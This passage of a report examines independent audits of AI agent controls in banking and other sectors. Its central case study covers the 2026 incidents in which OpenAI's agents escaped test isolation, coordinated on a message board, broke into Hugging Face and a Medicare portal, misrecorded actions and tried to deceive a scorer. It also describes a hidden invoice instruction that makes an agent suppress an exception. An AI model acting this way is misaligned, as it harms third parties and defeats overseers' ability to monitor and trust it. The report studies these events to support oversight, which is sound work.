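# Independent audits of AI agent controls in finance, healthcare and infrastructure

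## What a control claim is and why a deployer's word may not be enough

A tool-using agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as making payments or changing records, over several steps and with limited supervision. The organisation that runs an agent in its own work, such as a bank, hospital or utility, is the agent's deployer. The company that builds the underlying AI model is the developer, and a developer that runs its own agents is also a deployer. Deployers in regulated sectors have to answer to supervisors for what their systems do, so they make control claims, which are statements about the limits they have put on their agents. A deployer might claim that an agent cannot spend above a set amount, that a person approves large actions, or that staff can switch the agent off. In an independent audit, a party that the deployer does not control checks these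 claims and issues a signed opinion.

Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) think a conventional audit of the model is enough for a classifier that scores an application for a human who then decides. They contrast this with a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone's approval in between. That agent holds credentials and acts between human reviews, so an auditor also has to find out what it did.

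### A payment agent at work

A hypothetical bank offers small firms an agent for paying their suppliers. On Monday, a furniture maker tells the agent to pay the invoices due that week. The agent searches the firm's mailbox, finds an invoice for £18,400 from a timber merchant, matches it with the purchase order and delivery note, checks the balance and drafts a payment. The bank requires a person to decide on any payment above £10,000, so the furniture maker's bookkeeper gets a request on her phone, reads it and approves it. A separate payment service sends the money. The agent writes an entry in its log and goes on to the next invoice.

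If a supervisor asked whether this agent was under control, the bank's risk manager would probably make six claims:

- The agent cannot send more than £25,000 in one payment or £60,000 in a day.
- Its permissions cover one account and one mailbox, and it holds no credential for sending money by itself.
- A person approves every payment above £10,000 and every payment to a new payee.
- Monitoring software looks for odd patterns, such as several payments to one account within an hour, and alerts staff.
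- The bank logs every action the agent takes, along with any approval that belongs to it.
- Staff can shut the agent down within a minute, and payments still in the queue then stay there.

Published designs contain much the same elements, often in more detail. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for turning an organisation's duties into an agent's technical set-up, ties each approval to a particular account, payee, amount, currency and date, so a change to these details requires a new approval. If the system loses its durable record of actions, it blocks new payments. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules that travel with an agent, links each rule for a retail bank's payments agent to fields that an auditor could look up, such as the customer's identity-check status and a risk score. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that manual approval of every action is unrealistic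 and proposes escalating to a human when a counterparty is new or an amount is unusual. Sometimes the law sets the approval requirements. According to *Banking Done Right* (2025), which describes the banking assistant Ryt AI, Malaysian rules require explicit user action for every transfer, and a payment to a merchant needs a second authentication factor only above 250 ringgit.

### Design and operation

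Everything described so far concerns a control's design. Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished a control's design from its operation, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing financial controls, defines both. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of listed companies.) A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect material errors and fraud, provided that competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person who performs it has that authority and competence.

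The bookkeeper's approval shows the difference. On paper the control is sound, because she sees the payee and the amount and can refuse. Suppose that in March the agent sends her ninety requests a day and she approves each one within two seconds. Suppose too that for six days after a software update her phone shows the payee's name without the account number. The bank's policy document and control claim have not changed since February, but for much of March nobody was checking the payments. American bank supervisors are aware of this problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 to guide its examiners on banks' use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) highlights the framework's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

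An auditor can test whether the control worked in March in several ways, which the PCAOB standard ranks by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff is the weakest and never suffices alone. Watching the control in use is stronger, and reading the relevant documents is stronger still. The strongest is re-performance, where the auditor carries out the check again instead of reading the deployer's result. Here the auditor could take every payment the agent made in March, work out again which ones needed approval, and then look for each approval and how long it took. Testing over a longer period yields more evidence. A control can have some deviations and still count as effective.

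The PCAOB wrote this standard for financial reporting, and it fits AI agents imperfectly. It treats an automated control as generally lower in risk than one that depends on an individual, if the IT controls around it work. A £25,000 cap in the payment service's code fits that description. An instruction in the agent's prompt to refuse suspicious invoices does not, although it is also automated in a sense, because a generative system may respond differently to similar prompts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports this point from the OCC framework ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). An auditor would want to know which of the six claims rest on ordinary code and which rest on the model following its instructions.

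### Neighbouring kinds of check

People use "audit" loosely for several activities with different purposes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI evaluation as an empirical assessment of a model or system to establish its safety properties, capabilities and risks, for instance by deliberately attacking it or running it on a benchmark. An evaluator could give the payment agent a thousand invoices containing hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the bank's spending cap was switched on in March.

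Internal monitoring does provide some evidence about March, but the bank runs it, chooses the alerts and decides how to respond to them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from auditing, which it defines as reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence, checking those actions against policy and assigning responsibility. An auditor can use monitoring data if they have reason to trust it.

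A regulator's examination comes closer to an independent audit. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by mid-2026 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine bank examinations. The bank does not control the examiner, so an examination meets half of the definition. But an examiner looks at the soundness of the whole bank and usually produces supervisory findings for that bank, while an auditor would sign an opinion on whether particular controls worked over a particular period.

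*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of an AI audit: rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The definition is aimed at developers of the most capable models, but it can also apply to a bank that uses one of those models to run a payment queue.

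### Four reasons to look past the deployer's word

The bank gains from a good result. It has spent money on the agent and wants to keep it running, and the manager who vouches for the controls may be the one who proposed the project. Even without lying, the bank can skew the result by picking easier test cases or filing an awkward exception under "known issue". Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are done by a firm that the audited organisation hires and pays, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, so using an outsider may weaken the incentive to report a good result without removing it.

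An honest bank may also not know what its agent did. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but leaves out three steps: a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent retried with altered content, and a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether the agent ran normally or got around the policy. They also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, no one can determine from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if the invented bank's log has no time of approval, no one can use it to check that approval came before payment. Experienced AI firms can have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI learned only after the event that its own agents had probably attacked another company.

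Logs, traces and reports usually come from the system under audit, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the agent, its provider or its host could alter them. In one case they work through, an invoice-checking agent produces a monthly attestation of its own exceptions. A supplier hides an instruction in a note that makes the agent suppress an exception, and the attestation comes out clean. Moving the log out of the agent's reach helps, but a member of staff with access to the host machine can still rewrite it. Ghanem and Al-Bander are reasoning about what each arrangement makes possible and do not measure how often it happens. They therefore rate records from 0 to 3 by who could have altered them undetected. Protection against alteration seems rare in practice, as only two of the approaches to agent records that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any.

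The agent running today may also differ from the one the bank tested. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* observes that behaviour can shift with prompts, tools, memories, model versions and outside services, and that a tool update can change what happens even when the agent's mandate stays the same. National Law Review warns that a vendor may add AI functions to an existing product without the bank appreciating how the risk has changed. Under the OCC framework, as summarised in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating such systems at a single point in time may therefore not be enough.

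Rapid change is a reason to distrust an old test, whoever ran it. An outside auditor's opinion also goes out of date, and Brundage and colleagues think it may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An auditor who visits once a year is less able to notice changes than a bank's own staff, who are there every day. Rapid change therefore favours outside checking only if the outsider can see changes as they happen.

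### The case for self-assessment

The obvious objection to auditing everything is cost. Keeping good records seems to add little overhead. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when a system checked each action before execution and wrote a tamper-evident record. Most of the expense probably comes from the skilled people needed to interpret the records. That expense would be hard to justify for a tool that only drafts internal memos, and the OCC framework puts internal productivity tools in its lowest illustrative risk tier.

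Confidentiality is also a serious concern. If the invented bank published the exact pattern of payments that sets off its alerts, thieves would keep their payments just short of it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately secret and that it takes an expert to interpret them. They answer that companies already show sensitive material, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (specialists whom a company hires to attack its systems). That seems right, although each additional reader of a bank's fraud rules still adds to the risk of a leak.

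Insiders also know things that an outsider would take weeks to discover, such as which fallback route the payment service uses when the approval app is down. As a compromise, the PCAOB standard for financial audits lets an outside auditor use the work of a company's internal auditors, to an extent that depends on their competence and objectivity. The auditor cannot use work by people with little objectivity, however competent they are. As the risk attached to a control rises, the auditor must do more of the work personally. For the payment agent, the auditor might accept the bank's own tests of mailbox permissions but re-perform the approval check.

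The shortage of auditors may be the hardest objection to meet. Field scans cited by Adan and colleagues found that AI auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems is how to increase the number of audit providers quickly without losing quality. If every deployer had to hire an outside auditor now, many of the people signing audits would be unable to tell a working control from a broken one. Independence would not make those auditors competent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say of their own scheme that a badly designed audit can get a high grade even though its results are irrelevant.

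### What "without relying" cannot mean

To inspect a bank's agent, an auditor needs the deployer to provide the logs, the configuration, a place to run tests and people to interview, whether voluntarily or because the law compels it. Even financial auditors collect written statements from management, in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and confirms that it has assessed them. But if the company restricts the auditor's work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

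If the bank rents its model from a developer, it may not be able to let an auditor test that model, because it may never have negotiated the right to do so. Developers generally decide who can evaluate their models and what form the access takes, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Their study covers twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, the authors coded it from documents, and none of the projects was an audit of a deployer, but the same concern applies to such audits. If an auditor picks the tests but runs them on a copy of the agent that the bank prepared for the audit, the results may not hold for the agent the bank actually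 uses.

"Without relying on the deployer" therefore means only that no conclusion in the opinion rests solely on the deployer's statements, or solely on records it could have made up or altered without detection. The deployer still supplies access and explanations.

### Four questions for comparing sectors

The case for an audit that meets this standard will be stronger in some settings than in others. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors that bank examiners may consider, including the consequence and reversibility of an action, the system's autonomy and permissions, and how traceable its outputs are. These factors are a reasonable start for other sectors too, with some additions about the auditor's own position.

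1. How grave is the harm, and how reversible? The OCC's examples of critical uses include an autonomous payment agent, in a tier that it describes as having low or no reversibility. If mistakes are small and easy to undo, the deployer can afford to discover them late, and so can everyone else.

2. Who besides the deployer holds records of what the agent did? The timber merchant and its bank both have their own record of the £18,400, which an auditor can compare with the deployer's log. They have no record of the bookkeeper's approval, or of a payment that the agent attempted and the cap blocked.

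3. Who has a legal right to inspect? Access under a contract can end when the findings are unwelcome. A supervisor with statutory powers does not need the deployer's consent, though having the power to look is different from having the staff and skills to do so.

4. How far do agents already act without approval? Autonomy matters more here than sophistication. The OCC's own example is that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions might pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Where a person still confirms every action, as the Malaysian rules require for transfers, an auditor's first job is to find out whether that person is really deciding anything.

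## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare in 2026: what the company knew and what outsiders found

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deploys AI agents as well as developing them. In June 2026, one of its agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, about 700 other OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed neither break-in at the time. It probably understands AI agents better than any bank or hospital does, so these lapses matter to anyone deciding how far to trust what deployers say about their own agents.

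### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

Most of what outsiders know about the run-up comes from OpenAI. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 traces the trouble to May, when some training tasks were impossible because the agents could not reach the files they needed. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Others found notes like this and added their own, creating a message board that OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet when they should not have. Around that time, an internal team noticed instances of both the message board use and the internet access.

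On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that the agents taking the tests were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Another alarm went off the next day, and staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took the service offline, made some fixes and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance.

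From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents moving through the company's own systems, but nobody yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI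 learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew in June that agents in separate test environments were talking to each other. If a regulator had asked on 9 July whether those agents were isolated, a senior manager would probably have said yes and believed it. The monitoring raised alarms, but people did too little about them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. An auditor could not have learned this from the monitoring policy, but one who asked what staff had done about each of June's alarms would have found the decision of 27 June. Only a visit within the two weeks after that decision could have prevented the attack.

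OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's records to recognise its own agents. Without Hugging Face's replies, it would have had only a set of stolen credentials and a suspicion that the agents were its own.

### One report from the company and one from outside

OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a joint outside analysis, which each posted on its own website. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

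OpenAI wrote its own report over about five weeks, drawing on its own systems and partly on METR's and Redwood's findings. It engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike worked as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI could see far more than any outsider. Its report covers the warnings since May, the damage at Hugging Face and what the agents did inside OpenAI's network up to 19 July. It does not settle how OpenAI should respond when agents misbehave in training or testing, because the company was still reviewing those procedures.

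OpenAI also asked for the outside investigation and set its limits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the parties agreed on 29 July on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

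Three people did the work on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on datasets that OpenAI supplied at their request. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set.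 The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The larger set of transcripts led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received conclusions based on a few hundred transcripts that the company had selected.

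To check how complete the final set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity, since many had small gaps. An auditor of a bank's agent could check a random sample of payments against log entries in the same way. But both of METR's datasets came from OpenAI, so the method could reveal a gap in one of them but not a gap that OpenAI had made in both.

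The investigators also could not be sure that the records were accurate. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately misrecorded, all of them small tests and easy to spot. METR thought that successful large-scale tampering would have left some intermediate cases behind, and found none, but it could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control over the underlying system to edit or delete messages, though METR thought it unlikely that they had done so to any important extent. A witnessed log, meaning a record whose fingerprint an outside party holds, could have removed much of that doubt.

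The volume of material also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and another summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR noticed no case of the model misleading the investigators on purpose, but says it cannot rule this out. The arrangement was open to common-cause failure, in which two checks miss the same fault because they share a component. METR says people could not have read so much material in the time available, which seems right.

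OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning to be published, while the investigators' private report to the company contained over a hundred. METR and Redwood state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal.

### What the outside investigation added

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them all from one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR found that agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

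Outsiders also changed the public account of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym asks an agent to obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness, and estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be beaten that way. Many agents with impossible tasks had worked out the hidden data by other means, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they wanted a way to deceive it. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

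As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade. The agents' instructions only warned that they would fail if they used any other route. The missing check became public only because outsiders asked detailed questions.

The investigators learned less about whether OpenAI's controls work. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. METR thought it likely that one of them, the classifiers that screen for cyber misuse, would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was out of scope. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI would care most about the company's claim, but still has only OpenAI's assurance that it is true. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its contents. The investigation only partly met the definition of an independent audit.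 The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the questions, the dates and the records, and nobody signed an opinion on any control.

One reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. METR has also asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation like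 this to take weeks or months.

However, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, and after their first visit it gave them more data when they asked. This suggests that it wanted more than a favourable headline. METR considers it very valuable to involve independent researchers early, and says the broader data greatly strengthened its report.

### The Medicare portal

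The Australian case came to light when the attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review its agents' earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Dates are in Australian time.

- **19 June** (18 June in the United States): An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending gets into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieves public and non-public data.
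- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm the vulnerability, rate the incident's impact as low and take the portal offline.
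- **19 September:** The responsible minister's team informs the prime minister's office.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to learn what its agent had done, and at least four more to tell the agency. More monitoring would have helped with the first delay, but the second happened because people who already had the facts in a document decided to wait.

In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency's staff went through their own logs to make sure that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This was a small example of an outside check, because OpenAI did not control the people doing it or the records they used. But the logs had been there since June, and nobody at the agency had noticed the intrusion in them. The agency was also not a neutral party, since its information security chief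 told the minister's office that he would seek an agreement with OpenAI that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

### What the hearing of 6 October established

In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled its response. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Staff had also seen the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify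 affected parties even if it had only partial information.

He also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This was probably the day's most important admission, because Hugging Face had at least noticed an intruder in its systems, whereas Services Australia depended entirely on OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, to learn of the breach.

The hearing was also told that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its models were helping it review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that this review of testing goes back to November 2025.

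Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they are not meant to. As evidence, he said that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That prompt warning is some evidence, but the claim otherwise rests on his statement. If the hack was as recent as the warning, it would also mean that an agent had got out of bounds again. Anthropic, a rival developer, also reported on its own records, telling the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

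The Australian government's own rapid review has added little that outsiders can check. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), relaying the Guardian, notes that it did not release the findings. The prime minister's department ran the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. The recommendations ask officials to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within set times, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they do not create any such duty. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists independent assessment of models among the obligations the government will consider for AI companies. Federal police told the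 parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### From a developer's tests to a bank's deployment

The two cases show that an organisation with deep expertise can be wrong about its own agents for weeks, even when its records contain the evidence. It is less clear whether the same is true of a bank or a hospital.

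The agents at Hugging Face were working under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, assigned them to break into software, and run tens of thousands of them at once. It had trained the main model, which it never meant to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. None of this is true of an agent that pays a furniture maker's suppliers. A bank could reasonably object that an accident in a laboratory is weak evidence about a finished product with narrow permissions.

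The objection is weaker for the other incidents. Of the agents that looked for ways around their limits in May, one had to complete a spreadsheet and others needed a file from a protein database. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending. These tasks are much closer to office work than hacking tests are. Still, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so its behaviour is weak evidence about how a bank's agent would behave with those safeguards on. The count of more than 100 organisations is also small relative to the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, and nobody has published a comparable count for deployed agents.

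The human failures probably carry over better to banks and hospitals. Someone on call received an alarm and judged that the work could continue, and the managers accountable for the controls did not learn what the alarm meant. Banks and hospitals also have alarms, night shifts and busy managers. Most of them will know less about AI agents than OpenAI does, although they also run fewer agents and give them less freedom.

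No auditor found anything in these cases, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants to use them as an argument for audits. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a search of its own data that no audit firm could afford. METR's team knew which week to look at and still could not read most of the material itself. An auditor therefore cannot search everything an agent has done, but it can follow up a sample of alarms and compare the deployer's log with records held by someone else. An auditor with a right to see OpenAI's list of known incidents in August could also have asked why Services Australia had not heard about one of them.

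Such questions are easier to ask for someone who does not need the company's goodwill. METR took no fee, but its work depends on good relations with developers, and its investigators knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these concerns affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

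## The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment: what changed when factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors

METR's dependence on developers' goodwill is a single case, so it cannot show how much such ties distort audits in general. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. Four economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the factories, and had independent engineers measure the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

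### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of factories in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year for about a day each time, sampled waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

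The scheme had several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

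### What the researchers changed

The regulator had itself looked for researchers to help reform the system, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* (J-PAL is a research network to which the four economists belong). The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them into a new scheme and left 240 in the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

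- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random 20% of the audited sites, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks", but the visits were unannounced.
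- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some factories in the old scheme, whose auditors did not know anyone might check their work. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories from both groups.

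### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range, which suggests that the cluster didn't come from factories complying as cheaply as possible. Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings met the standard, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

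The new scheme cut these false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors in the new scheme still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while 14% of backcheck readings fell there. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit, and the new scheme made no clear difference to that.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both schemes at the same time. The same firm reported more violations at factories to which the researchers had assigned it than at factories that had hired it. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the terms changed, which suggests that better auditors are not the main remedy for bad audits.

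Factories in the new scheme also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013), the team's report to its funder, states that biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old scheme and 150 under the new one.

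The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old scheme also made the estimated fall larger. The estimate dropped to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they think those readings were genuine. The share of readings that met the standard hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

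Duflo and colleagues also tested whether the regulator could get the same result by sending its own inspectors more often, raising inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year per factory. In preliminary results, the regulator issued more than twice as many citations but few extra costly penalties, and pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A later summary for the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by Grantome, describes a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, since inspectors had to visit and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up. The pollution estimates for audits and inspections are too imprecise to prove that audits work better, but more inspections were clearly not an easy substitute.

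### Which part made the difference

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audits of AI systems, cites the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common fund, rather than the audited firm, paid the auditors. Audits were more accurate under the scheme as a whole, but the trial does not show that the fund caused the improvement. The researchers introduced the fund together with random assignment and backchecks, and had too few factories to test each part separately.

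They also doubted that the parts would work well alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones no matter who paid. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Backchecks alone would deter little if lenient auditors still won the next contract. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

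There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy and for backchecks. When the new scheme began paying for accuracy, the pollution its auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old scheme. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked at one factory in the old scheme also reported more accurately at other factories in that scheme, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. The trial offers no similar evidence for the central fund, so a law that only took the fee out of the deployer's hands would copy the part of the scheme with the least evidence of its own.

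### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Brundage and colleagues argue that independence makes frontier AI audits credible because auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. By this reasoning, people should eventually stop believing an audit firm that sells worthless opinions.

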